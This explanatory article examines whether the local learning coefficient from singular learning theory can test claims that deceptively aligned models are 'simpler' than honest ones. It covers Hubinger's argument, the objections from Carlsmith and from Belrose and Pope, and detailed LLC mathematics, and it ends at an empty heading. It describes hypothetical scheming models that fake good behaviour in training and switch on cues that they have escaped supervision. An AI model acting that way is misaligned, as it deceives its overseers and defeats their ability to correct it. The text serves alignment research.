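# Testing claims about which neural network solutions are simpler with the local learning coefficient

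## Simplicity claims in AI safety and why they are hard to test

In AI safety research, a simplicity claim is a claim that one kind of trained solution is simpler than another and therefore more likely to result from training. Such claims matter most in the debate over deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training only because doing so helps it pursue some other goal later. Some researchers think training will tend to produce deceptive systems because they are simpler than honest ones. Others think the evidence supports the opposite conclusion, or that "simpler" has no clear meaning here. Researchers may be able to test some of these claims by measuring the local learning coefficient (LLC), a number from the mathematical theory of Bayesian learning.

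### Training and the loss landscape

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Large language models have billions of them. To train a network, developers choose a loss, which measures how badly the network does on the training data, and then run stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step of SGD takes a small batch of data, computes which small change to the parameters would lower the loss on that batch fastest, and makes that change. Developers periodically save a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint.

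The loss landscape can be pictured as a map where each point is a possible setting of the parameters and the height of the ground is the loss. Training moves the parameters downhill, and a minimum is a point from which no small step leads lower. Unlike a real valley, which usually has a single lowest point, a neural network's loss landscape typically has directions in which one can move away from a minimum without changing the loss, and sometimes without changing what the network computes at all (Hoogland, 2025, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*). Degeneracy is the extent to which parameters can vary near a solution with little or no rise in the loss.

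Low loss determines what a network does on the training data but leaves much of its behavior on other inputs undetermined. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) illustrates this with an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A network learns to sort blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. It could be sorting by color or by shape, since both rules fit the training data. When the colors are swapped, networks consistently sort by color. The color rule and the shape rule are competing solutions, meaning two parameter settings of one network that fit the training data equally well but behave differently on other inputs. A learning procedure's inductive bias is its tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others.

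Inductive bias can be strong enough that ordinary training passes by many solutions that fit the training data but generalize badly. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately searched for such solutions by adding a term to the loss that rewarded failure on held-out data. They found many "poisoned" networks with nearly perfect accuracy on the training data but less than 53% on test data, where guessing would give 50%. Many of these networks lay close to the path of an ordinary training run, which finished with 98.5% test accuracy.

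### The argument that deception is simpler

Developers can often resolve an ambiguity such as color versus shape with better data. In Hubinger's other example, a game-playing agent learned to run to the right because the coin it was meant to fetch was always at the right-hand edge, and varying the coin's position fixes this. Better data doesn't fix deceptive alignment in the same way, because a model that understands what its developers want, and does it in order to get through training, will pass any training example that an aligned model passes. If both models fit all the training data, only inductive bias can determine which one training produces.

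Hubinger compares three kinds of model, all of which understand the training objective perfectly. An internally aligned model has that objective as its own goal. A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what its developers want and doing it, so it needs only a reliable pointer to their wishes. The deceptively aligned model wants something else over the long term, and works out for itself that cooperating is the way to get it. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that a model's complexity is a sum:

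complexity of model ≈ complexity of world model + complexity of planning procedure + complexity of goal

All three models must understand the world and be able to plan, so the first two terms are the same for each and only the complexity of the goal differs. The internally aligned model must encode the full specification of what its developers want. The corrigibly aligned model must encode a pointer that is correct in every case, which is simpler but still grows with the complexity of the task. The deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including the simplest, such as making paperclips or collecting gold coins, so the complexity of its goal stays fixed. If the training objective is complex enough, the deceptive model is therefore the simplest of the three.

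The same reasoning has a counting version. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a May 2026 post that revisits the dispute, gives the general form: if a process draws from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. There is roughly one way to have exactly the right goal, but a great many wrong goals would lead a clever model to behave well in training.

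All this assumes that training finds the simplest solution whatever route it takes. Hubinger leans slightly toward that view, and cites work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who found that SGD reaches a given function about as often as random sampling of parameters does when only the samples that fit the data are kept. He also considers the opposite case, in which the route matters a lot, and still expects deception. He argues that early in training a network picks up rough proxies for what its developers want. Perfecting those proxies takes many steps with diminishing returns. Turning them into long-term goals takes few steps and improves performance immediately, because the model then has an incentive to use everything it has learned about the training objective.

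Hubinger considers it unclear how strong the pull would be. He describes it as being some number of bits "underwater", where each bit is one halving of the possibilities. Ten bits might be easy to overcome, but ten thousand would mean rethinking how training works.

### Objections

In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, part of a report on deceptive alignment, which he calls scheming, Carlsmith (2023) accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models but doubts that the advantage is large. In his example, a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to store 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, so leaving one out would free a millionth of the model's capacity. This overstates the saving, because a schemer must also understand honesty to fake it. It saves only the extra parameters needed to turn a concept it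 already has into a goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the advantage is at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model's capacity.

Whether a difference of 50 bits is small depends on how training converts simplicity into probability. Carlsmith is most convinced by the idea that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other work, in which case 50 out of a trillion hardly matters. But if each extra bit of description halves a solution's probability, 50 bits make the odds about a quadrillion to one. Carlsmith thinks Hubinger assumes something like this halving rule, which Carlsmith does not take for granted. They could therefore accept the same number of bits and reach very different estimates of the risk.

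Belrose and Pope criticize the form of the argument by constructing a parallel one with a false conclusion, that training should produce networks that memorize rather than generalize. Networks that generalize must compute fairly specific functions, while networks that only memorize their training data can do anything on new inputs, so there are far more ways to memorize. For a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples, the number of functions that fit the examples is 19,999 raised to the power 99,999,008, and almost all of them are useless on new sums. Yet real networks trained on this problem do generalize. According to Belrose and Pope, both arguments rest on the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give equal probability to every outcome in the absence of a reason to do otherwise, and nothing about SGD justifies that rule.

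They parody the simplicity argument in a similar way. A network that memorizes its training data could output a constant everywhere else, which is about as simple as a function gets, but training does not select that either. They read the evidence as showing that inductive bias works against scheming. For example, networks favor functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behavior drastically on a subtle cue that it has escaped supervision. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their point about smooth functions is itself a simplicity claim, with smoothness as the measure.

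The parody refutes any argument that counts functions and treats them all as equally likely, but it is weaker against arguments that count the ways of implementing each function. In the discussion below the post, Hubinger and others replied that this second count is the right one. A simple rule needs only part of the available program or network, and the rest can take any value without affecting the result. A simple rule can therefore be implemented in far more ways than a memorized table, so this count predicts that networks will generalize. Hubinger added that he would be happy to count over the actual parameter space of a neural network, but that nobody understood that space well enough to do it. His critics also wanted to do the calculation in parameter space, weighted by the distribution from which training draws its starting parameters, though they would not call the result a counting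 argument.

The two sides agree on a lot. If both would accept an answer based on parameter space, measurement might settle part of the dispute.

### Four meanings of "simple"

In AI safety arguments, "simplicity" can refer to at least four quantities, and which solution is simplest depends on the quantity used.

| Sense of "simple" | What one would count | Does it favor deception? |
|---|---|---|
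| Short description | The length of the shortest program that does what the network does | Yes, according to Hubinger |
| Few parameters | The parameters that the network uses to encode its algorithm | Perhaps slightly; Carlsmith notes that a schemer's extra reasoning may need parameters of its own |
| Large volume | The amount of parameter space around a solution where the loss stays nearly as low | Unknown |
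| Fast computation | The work that the network does to produce an answer | No; the deceptive model has to do extra reasoning |

The two sides come closest to agreeing on the last row. Carlsmith treats a schemer's extra reasoning as the main argument against schemers among those that look only at the finished model. Hubinger concedes the point but discounts it, because the smallest network that can fit a dataset tends to generalize worst, so developers who want capable models will move away from any bias toward speed. Anyone who claims that deception is simpler therefore has to say in which sense, and show that SGD selects for simplicity in that sense more than in the others.

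Short description is the hardest of the four to measure. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and no general procedure can find the shortest program. There is also no standard way to turn a large network into a program whose length could be measured. Carlsmith leaves open how to count the parameters in use, although that measure sounds more concrete.

A simplicity claim can also be impossible to refute because of how "simpler" is defined. If one chooses a description language that gives short descriptions to likely outcomes, "simpler" just means "more likely". Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity, and Belrose and Pope raise the same complaint. Measuring simplicity by volume comes close to this problem. If training drew parameters at random and kept those that fit, a solution's share of the volume, suitably weighted, would be its probability by definition. Even then,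 it would be a question of fact which of two solutions has the larger volume, and whether SGD behaves enough like a random draw for the volume to matter.

### What a test would need

These questions matter in practice because developers may have to show that a system is safe by making a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Its main claim might be that a model will not sabotage the work of the company that deploys it. Narrower claims support the main claim, and test results or other evidence support the narrower claims.

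Deceptive alignment leaves a gap in such a safety case. If an aligned model and a deceptive one would both pass a test, passing it does not change the odds between them, which were set by inductive bias. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard testing cannot give assurance about widely deployed general systems, because two networks may perform equally well in training while computing their answers in essentially different ways. Someone writing a safety case could fill the gap with a simplicity claim, adding the premise that this training process favors the aligned solution. A critic might answer with Hubinger's argument that it favors the deceptive one. Either way, much of the argument would depend on a claim that no one has checked.

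Testing the claim requires a quantity defined precisely enough that two people who disagree about deception would compute the same number. It also requires a way to estimate that number for a real checkpoint with billions of parameters, since a definition that works only on paper can't be used to test a model that someone wants to deploy. Finally, the number has to yield a prediction that could turn out false. Carlsmith gives an example of such a prediction. If training selects very hard for simple goals, and if the path training takes does not matter, then a model trained only to fetch gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, if that happens to be the simplest long-term goal available. He doubts this would happen, but the prediction could be tested, unlike the general statement that schemers are simpler.

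The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a candidate measure of simplicity. It is the exponent that describes how quickly the volume of nearly optimal parameters around a solution shrinks as the tolerated loss goes to zero. A lower LLC means a more degenerate solution. Under certain conditions, the LLC predicts which of two equally accurate solutions Bayesian learning favors, and researchers can estimate it from a checkpoint.

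The idea comes from singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei introduced the estimation method in 2023. In *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) presented the method to safety researchers and asked, as a motivating question, whether one could tell a deceptively aligned model from one that is not. They answered cautiously that two models with different values differ in kind, but that models with equal values may or may not. They also warned that the estimates were finicky to obtain.

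Much of this work has come from Timaeus, a research organization announced in October 2023, with an agenda established by Murfet and Hubinger as one of its advisers. Some papers from 2026 carry the name Resolution instead. Resolution is a new nonprofit rather than a renamed Timaeus. It started in June 2026 with a founding team from Timaeus, including Murfet and Hoogland, and from the Alignment Team of the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, the founders launched it as Sequent and renamed it two weeks later, after discovering that a friend's startup was already using that name.

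## What the local learning coefficient is and what it predicts

The definition of the LLC starts from a distinction between regular and singular statistical models. A neural network is a statistical model because it assigns probabilities to outputs, as a language model does for every possible next word. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard definition of a regular model, which has two conditions. Different parameter settings must always give different predictions, and a small step in any parameter direction must change the predictions at a rate above zero. The Fisher information matrix measures this rate, to second order, in each direction. A model that fails either condition is singular.

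Neural networks are singular. Many contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. Doubling every weight leading into such a unit and halving every weight leading out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. This symmetry exists throughout the parameter space, so it does little to tell solutions apart. Other redundancies exist only at particular solutions. For example, if all the weights leading out of a unit are zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without changing the function (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*). In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet says the theory is interesting because different kinds of solution have different kinds of degeneracy.

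### The volume law

Take a parameter setting w* at a local minimum of the population loss. This is the average loss over the whole distribution from which the training examples come, rather than over the examples themselves. Draw a ball around w*, small enough that no point in it has a lower loss. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss is within ε of its value at w*. As ε goes to zero, this volume follows a law that Watanabe discovered:

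V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC. The whole number m is the multiplicity, which sets the power of the logarithm, and c is a constant. When m is 1, the logarithmic factor equals 1, so the volume is proportional to ε^λ. Watanabe stated the law for the whole parameter space, and Lau and colleagues adapted it to the neighborhood of a single solution.

For the two-parameter loss w1² + w2², the points with loss at most ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, and the exponent of ε is 1, so the LLC is 1.

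The loss w1² × w2⁴ is at most ε when |w1| × w2² is at most √ε. With both parameters between −1 and 1, every value of w1 meets this condition if |w2| is below ε^(1/4), which gives a strip of area 4ε^(1/4). Beyond the strip, the allowed range of w1 narrows as |w2| grows, and this part adds almost the same area. The total is about 8ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4.

| Loss | LLC | Multiplicity | Area at ε = 0.0001 | Area at ε = 0.00000001 |
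|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 1 | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.000000031 |
| w1² × w2² | 1/2 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.0041 |
| w1² × w2⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.080 |

When the tolerance falls by a factor of 10,000, the disc's area shrinks by the same factor, while the area of the region for w1² × w2⁴ shrinks only about tenfold.

Two rules in Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, give the same answers without integration. If a loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, its coefficient is the sum of theirs, and if it is a product of such terms, its coefficient is the smallest of theirs. For example, w² has coefficient 1/2 and w⁴ has 1/4, so w1² + w2² has 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and w1² × w2⁴ has 1/4. In Levine's example, w1² × w2², both factors have coefficient 1/2, and this tie raises the multiplicity to 2, which introduces the logarithm.

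Lau and colleagues also interpret the LLC as the number of extra bits of information needed to halve an already small error. One bit halves a set of possibilities. Halving a small error tolerance multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ), so it takes λ more bits to pick out the smaller region.

In a regular model with d parameters, the loss near its minimum is a quadratic bowl that rises in every direction. The points within tolerance ε fill an ellipsoid whose d axes each have a length proportional to √ε. Its volume is therefore proportional to ε^(d/2), so the LLC is d/2, or half a bit per parameter. Every such minimum has the same LLC, so the LLC can't be used to distinguish them. In a singular model, the LLC can be much lower than d/2 and can differ between solutions.

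In simple cases, one can find the LLC by counting. Murfet gives the example of a loss with ten parameters that depends on only eight of them, through a sum of eight squares. The other two directions are free, so the LLC is 8/2 = 4. The LLC also falls when the loss rises more slowly than a square. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026), an economics paper, gives a formula for solutions that require several separate conditions to hold. A condition adds 1/2 to the LLC if the loss rises as the square of the amount by which the condition fails, and 1/4 if it rises as the fourth power.

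### From volume to posterior odds

Bayesian learning starts with a prior, a probability distribution over parameter settings before any data arrive. Multiplying each setting's prior probability by the probability that setting assigns to the data, then rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior. The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct output, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A setting with an average loss of L nats on n independent examples therefore assigns the data a probability of e^(−nL).

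To compare two solutions, one adds up the posterior weight in a region around each. The free energy of a region is the negative logarithm of this weight before rescaling, so a lower free energy means a more probable region. The volume law enters because a setting whose loss is higher than the minimum by much more than 1/n contributes almost nothing. The weight of the region is then roughly e^(−nL) × V(1/n), where L is now the loss at the solution itself. Substituting the volume law and taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

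free energy = nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + terms that stay bounded as n grows

For two solutions A and B, subtracting one free energy from the other gives the logarithm of the posterior odds. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the result in this form, up to smaller terms:

log odds of A over B ≈ n × (loss of B − loss of A) + (LLC of B − LLC of A) × log n

If the losses are equal, the first term vanishes and the solution with the lower LLC has the advantage. The odds in its favor grow as n raised to the power of the LLC gap. Bayesian learning then favors the simpler of the two solutions, if "simpler" means more degenerate. This doesn't show that a low LLC goes with simplicity in any other sense, or that gradient training also favors low-LLC solutions.

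Jin proves a version of this result and illustrates it with a worker who wants to explain a failed career. The model has two parameters, ability and circumstances, and two explanations fit the data perfectly. Either the worker has no ability, in which case circumstances could be anything, or ability and circumstances each have one exact value at which their effects cancel out. The no-ability explanation is a line with LLC 1/2, and the cancellation is a single point with LLC 1. After n observations, most of the posterior weight near the line lies in a strip of width about 1/√n, and most of the weight near the point lies in a disc of radius about 1/√n. Because the disc shrinks in two directions and the strip in only one, the odds for the no-ability explanation grow as √n, even though both explanations fit the data equally well.

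The free energy formula also predicts how well a Bayesian learner will do on new data. The expected loss on the next example is the increase in expected free energy when that example is added to the dataset. The λ log n term increases by about λ/n, so if the model can represent the true distribution, the expected loss exceeds the best possible loss by about λ/n. A lower coefficient therefore means better predictions, but only for new examples from the same distribution as the training data.

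### Why the losses have to be equal

Suppose that A has an LLC 10 lower than B and that n is 1,000,000. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the difference in LLC favors A by about 138 nats, or odds of 10^60 to 1. But the other term multiplies the difference in loss by a million, so A's advantage disappears if B's loss is lower by just 0.000138 nats per example.

Differences of that size are easy to miss if you look only at accuracy. Suppose A and B both answer every training example correctly, but A gives the correct answer a probability of 99.90% and B gives it 99.95%. Their accuracy is the same, but B's loss is lower by about 0.0005 nats per example. Over a million examples that comes to 500 nats, which easily outweighs B's higher LLC.

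The loss matters more relative to the LLC as the amount of data increases, because n grows much faster than log n. Suppose B's loss is 0.001 nats lower than A's and its LLC is 10 higher. At n = 1,000, the formula favors A, because B gains 1 nat from its lower loss but loses 69 from its higher LLC. At n = 1,000,000, B gains 1,000 nats and loses 138, so the formula favors B. The preference switches at about 117,000 examples. Murfet describes this pattern as a sequence of jumps, with the posterior first favoring crude but highly degenerate solutions and then moving to more accurate and more complex ones as data accumulate.

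Even equal population losses may not be enough. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020) studied solutions that have the same population loss but make different predictions on the data. In their example, a model that can only produce an S-shaped curve has to fit a symmetrical hump. It does best by fitting either the rising side or the falling side, and by symmetry the two fits are equally good on average. In any finite sample, one fit does better by chance. The total difference over the sample typically grows as √n, which eventually outweighs any multiple of log n. If the difference in loss between two solutions varies from example to example with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, chance alone will typically produce a gap of around 200 nats in a million examples.

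The clean prediction therefore applies to solutions that give essentially the same probabilities on the training distribution and differ only on inputs outside it. The deceptive model in Hubinger's argument might fit this description, since it imitates an aligned model throughout training. But it would have to match the aligned model's probabilities as well as pass the same tests.

Watanabe's theorem also has technical conditions, one of which is that the best solutions all make the same predictions. The conditions hold if the loss is smooth enough and some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable these conditions are for real data.

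### Reparametrization and flatness

The idea that good solutions lie in broad regions of low loss is older than the LLC. Researchers have often measured the breadth of a minimum by its flatness, using the Hessian. This matrix of second derivatives describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that such measures can change even when the network still computes the same function.

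Their argument applies the scaling symmetry of ReLUs to whole layers, which changes the curvature but not the function. Consider a network with one ReLU, an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b, that has to output 1 when the input is 1. For positive a, the squared error is (ab − 1)². The largest curvature is 4 at a = 1 and b = 1, and about 200 at a = 10 and b = 0.1. By this measure the second setting is fifty times sharper, although both give the same output for every input. Dinh and colleagues proved that, starting from any minimum whose Hessian is not zero, this rescaling can make the largest curvature arbitrarily high.

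They found a different problem with measuring flatness by the volume of the whole connected region in which the loss stays within a fixed tolerance. The same rescaling extends this region without limit, so the volume is infinite for every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers, and these minima are all equally flat by this measure.

The LLC avoids both problems because it is an exponent and because it refers to a small ball around the solution. Lau and colleagues prove that it stays the same under any smooth and smoothly reversible change of coordinates that preserves the loss. Near the solution, such a change stretches or squeezes volumes by a factor that lies between two positive constants, c1 and c2, so the new volume lies between c1 × V(ε) and c2 × V(ε). Multiplying a volume by a constant doesn't affect how fast it shrinks as ε goes to zero, so the exponent and the multiplicity stay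 the same. In the one-unit network, the LLC is 1/2 at both settings.

The proof works only in the limit. At any fixed tolerance, V(ε) itself does change with the coordinates.

Degeneracy causes another problem for measures based on the Hessian. The classical approximation to the free energy includes half the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. If the loss is flat to second order in even one direction, as is normal in neural networks, the determinant is zero and its logarithm is undefined.

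This does not rule out every notion of flatness. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is one of several proposals to fix the measure after Dinh and colleagues' work. Researchers still dispute the link between flatness and generalization, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks in which both flat and sharp models generalize perfectly.

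### What the leading terms leave out

The comparison of loss and LLC ignores terms that grow more slowly than log n. Ignoring them is harmless for large enough n, but log n grows so slowly that they can matter at realistic dataset sizes. Increasing n from a million examples to a trillion only doubles log n, from 13.8 to 27.6.

The multiplicity is the least serious of these problems. At a million examples, log log n is about 2.6, so each extra unit of multiplicity lowers the free energy by about 2.6 nats.

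Differences in the constant c in the volume law can affect volume far more than differences in the LLC. The constant reflects, among other things, how steeply the loss rises in the directions where it rises. Two solutions can have the same loss and the same LLC, while the loss around one of them curves half as sharply in 1,000 directions, a small number in a network with billions of parameters. That solution's volume is then larger by a factor of 2^500, or about 347 nats, which is more than twice the effect of an LLC gap of 10 at a million examples.

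As Jin notes, the prior affects the odds only through the ratio of its densities at the two solutions, which stays constant as the amount of data grows. This holds as long as both densities are positive. Watanabe points out an exception, Jeffreys' prior, which is based on the Fisher information and is zero at singularities. A singular model with this prior has a coefficient of at least d/2, so degenerate solutions lose their usual advantage.

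Each LLC describes one neighborhood, but the same kind of solution may occur in many places. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) divides the parameter space into separate regions and computes the total free energy from the regions' free energies. If a solution occurs in k equally good regions, their posterior weights add up, which raises the solution's log odds by log k. For instance, swapping two hidden units along with their connections gives another copy of the same network. If all the units differ, each reordering gives a distinct copy, but reordering 50 identical units changes nothing, so the number of copies falls by a factor of 50!. This lowers the solution's log odds by about 148 nats, which is again more than the LLC gap in the example.

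The theorem describes the limit as the number of examples goes to infinity, and it doesn't give the number a particular network needs before the leading terms dominate. In the AXRP interview, Murfet says the lower-order terms are unknown, so the predicted jumps might not occur even in toy systems. Researchers had to run experiments to find out whether they did.

### Dependence on the data

The LLC depends on the data distribution as well as the network, because it describes the shape of the population loss, which is an average over that distribution. Changing the data can therefore change the LLC even if the parameters stay the same.

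The LLC at a given solution depends on the data as well as the model. For example, consider a model with output w1 × x1 + w2 × x2, where the correct output is always zero and the loss is the squared error. If x1 and x2 vary independently around zero, the loss behaves like w1² + w2² and the LLC at the solution w1 = w2 = 0 is 1. If x2 is zero in all the data, w2 has no effect on the loss and the LLC at the same point is 1/2. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) calls a data source regular for a model if the loss has a single minimum and curves upward from it in every direction. By this definition, the two-weight model is regular when both inputs vary and singular when x2 is always zero.

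Anyone who claims that one solution has a lower LLC than another therefore has to say which data they mean, because a ranking on the text from a model's first stage of training may not hold on the examples from a later stage. Wang and Murfet see this as an opportunity, since developers could change the training data to raise the LLC of a solution they don't want.

Chen and Murfet (2025) argue in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* that LLC estimates for language models don't respond to patterns in the data below a certain strength. In their view, the estimates describe the loss for a simplified data distribution that keeps only the stronger patterns.

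Inputs that never occur in the data don't affect the population loss, so they don't affect the LLC either. Yet these are the inputs on which competing solutions differ. Two solutions can have different LLCs because they compute their answers in different ways, but we can't predict from the LLCs alone what either network will do in a new situation. Levine notes that the theory doesn't guarantee that Bayesian learning will prefer the solution the developers intended over a shortcut that matches it on the training distribution.

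## Which kind of simplicity the coefficient measures

A low LLC means that many parameter settings near a solution have almost the same loss. Hubinger's argument that deception is simpler is instead about the length of a model's description. Researchers have proved that the LLC and description length are related, but in some settings a longer program can have the lower LLC.

### A code based on volume

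One way to define simplicity by description length is to imagine a sender who must transmit a dataset to a receiver in as few bits as possible. In a two-part code, the sender first describes a probability distribution, then sends the data using a code suited to that distribution, where an outcome of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. A more accurate distribution shortens the second part but may take longer to describe. The minimum description length principle is to choose the distribution that makes the total shortest.

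The classical version of this principle covers only regular models. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extended it to singular ones. They proved that there is a two-part code for n examples with

excess length = λ log n − (m−1) log log n + terms that stay bounded as n grows

The excess is relative to the code that sender and receiver could use if both already knew the true distribution. The coefficient λ and multiplicity m are the same as in the volume law.

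The sender and receiver share the network's architecture but not its weights. They agree on a tolerance ε and draw up the same finite list of distributions, chosen so that every distribution the network can produce is within ε of one on the list. The distance is the extra loss per example from using one distribution in place of the other. Each distribution on the list then gets a codeword of length

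log (volume of the whole parameter space ÷ volume of the parameters within ε of this distribution)

A distribution that many parameter settings produce therefore has a short codeword. To send a dataset, the sender finds the distribution that best fits the data and picks the nearest one on the list. The sender then sends its codeword, followed by the data encoded using that listed distribution.

The best tolerance is proportional to 1/n. With a coarser list, the mismatch on each example would add extra code length, and the total over the dataset would grow with n. A finer list would lengthen the codeword without shortening the encoded data, because n examples only determine the true distribution to within about 1/n. At this tolerance, the volume law gives the codeword a length of λ log n to leading order.

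The two-parameter losses from the previous section show the difference. Both parameters run from −1 to 1, so the whole space has area 4. For w1² + w2², the codeword takes 13.6 bits at n = 10,000 and 26.9 bits at n = 100,000,000. For w1² × w2⁴, it takes 2.4 and 5.7 bits at the same values of n.

The theorem assumes that the network can represent the true distribution exactly and that the examples are independent draws from it. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language, because each word depends on the ones before it. For pretraining, they suggest treating each full context window of text as one example. They say their framework doesn't yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

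A more serious difficulty in applying the theorem to competing solutions is that the codeword describes a distribution, not a parameter setting. λ is the lowest LLC of any setting that produces the true distribution. If an aligned and a deceptive model give the same probabilities throughout training, they share one codeword, so the theorem doesn't show that the model with the lower LLC has the shorter description.

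Urdshals and colleagues offer a less formal argument for individual solutions. A computer stores weights on a grid, and a coarser grid needs fewer bits. If the grid cell around a solution can have at most the volume of the region where the loss stays within ε, then a network with d parameters needs about (λ/d) × log2(1/ε) bits per parameter. But a cell that meets this condition may still not fit inside the region. For example, if the loss is w1² and w2 has no effect, the low-loss region at a tolerance of 0.0001 is a strip 0.02 wide and 2 long. A square cell with sides of 0.2 has the same area but is ten times too wide. The link to practical compression is therefore partly empirical. In their experiments, language models with higher estimated LLCs tended to be harder to compress.

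### The shortest program

The two-part code depends on the architecture, so the same distribution may have a short description with one network and a long one with another. Description length in the stricter sense, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program in a general-purpose language that describes the distribution.

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect the LLC to this stricter notion through the Solomonoff distribution. This is the probability that a universal computer will output a given string when its input is a stream of random bits. A program of length ℓ contributes 2^(−ℓ), so strings with short programs are the most probable. The negative logarithm of this probability serves as a code length, and Troiani and Murfet prove that for n independent examples it is at most

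n × (average loss of the best parameters on the data) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + bounded terms

The proof constructs a single program that imitates a Bayesian learner. The program starts with the whole parameter space, outputs an example using the parameters at the center, then picks a smaller cell at random according to the prior and repeats the process there. The cells shrink fast enough that the program's probability for any dataset stays within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian learner's. Because the program has a fixed length, including it in the Solomonoff distribution adds only a constant to the bound.

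This is only an upper bound, and much shorter programs may exist. For example, if a learner doesn't know that a coin lands heads with probability 1/3, λ is 1/2, so the λ log n term is about 10 bits after a million tosses and 20 bits after a trillion. A program that contains the number 1/3 needs only a fixed number of bits to specify it, however many tosses there are, and with enough data λ log n will exceed that number. The coefficient measures how quickly the number of bits needed to locate good parameters grows with precision, which can be high even if the parameters have a short description.

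### Programs that tolerate errors

The LLC can also differ between programs that compute the same function. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, study this with Turing machines, which are abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine by looking up that machine's rules on a separate tape. Murfet and Troiani replace each entry in the rule table with a probability distribution, so the universal machine has some chance of misreading the entry at each lookup. Ordinary programs then become points in a continuous parameter space, and each correct program has an LLC.

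All correct programs give the same answers in this setting, so their losses are exactly equal on every dataset and the choice between them depends on the LLC. Murfet and Troiani show that the loss near a correct program is within constant factors of the squared probability of a wrong answer, averaged over inputs. How fast the loss rises therefore depends on which misreadings make the output wrong.

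Suppose a program needs one particular entry and looks it up once. If the chance of misreading is ε, the answer is wrong with probability ε. The loss behaves like ε², so this entry adds 1/2 to the LLC. Now suppose the program looks up the entry three times and goes with the majority. The answer is wrong only if at least two of the three readings are wrong, which has probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

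For small ε, the loss is now about 9ε⁴, and the entry adds only 1/4 to the coefficient. With five readings it would add 1/6, and an entry that never affects the answer adds nothing.

A longer program can therefore have a lower LLC. Ten entries that the program looks up once each add 5 to the LLC, while sixteen entries protected by a vote of three add 4. To leading order, the posterior odds in favor of the longer, more robust program grow in proportion to n, reaching a million to one at a million examples.

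The example assumes that the voting rules are never misread. Murfet and Troiani's theorem has the same limitation, because it allows only a chosen set of k possible errors. If a program still gives the right answer whenever at most C of these errors occur, its LLC within this restricted space is at most k/(2(C+1)). But if every kind of error is possible, the universal machine can misread the rule that writes the final answer, and no later step can correct the mistake. Murfet and Troiani therefore make no claim about the LLC in the full space. Whether adding error correction lowers the LLC depends on which errors can occur.

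They also work through a small machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. It moves right past each B and switches to an "accept" state when it reads an A. Its rule table has 30 possible errors. When they ran the machine for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters, 24 of these errors never changed the answer if they occurred just once. For instance, what the machine writes on the tape after accepting doesn't matter. For these 24 errors, the theorem gives a coefficient of at most 6, compared with 12 for a regular model with 24 parameters. Much of the degeneracy comes from rules that barely matter in such short runs, and the machine has no deliberate error correction.

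The loss around a program contains more information about how it works than the LLC, which is a single number. Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, compared 38,019 very simple machines that all gave the right answers on a set of test strings. Some of these machines sent accepted and rejected strings through separate intermediate states, while others mixed them. They shifted the data slightly toward one input and measured how samples of parameters around each machine responded. The responses separated the two groups. The loss around two solutions with equal LLCs might therefore still distinguish them.

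### Does the theory explain why networks generalize?

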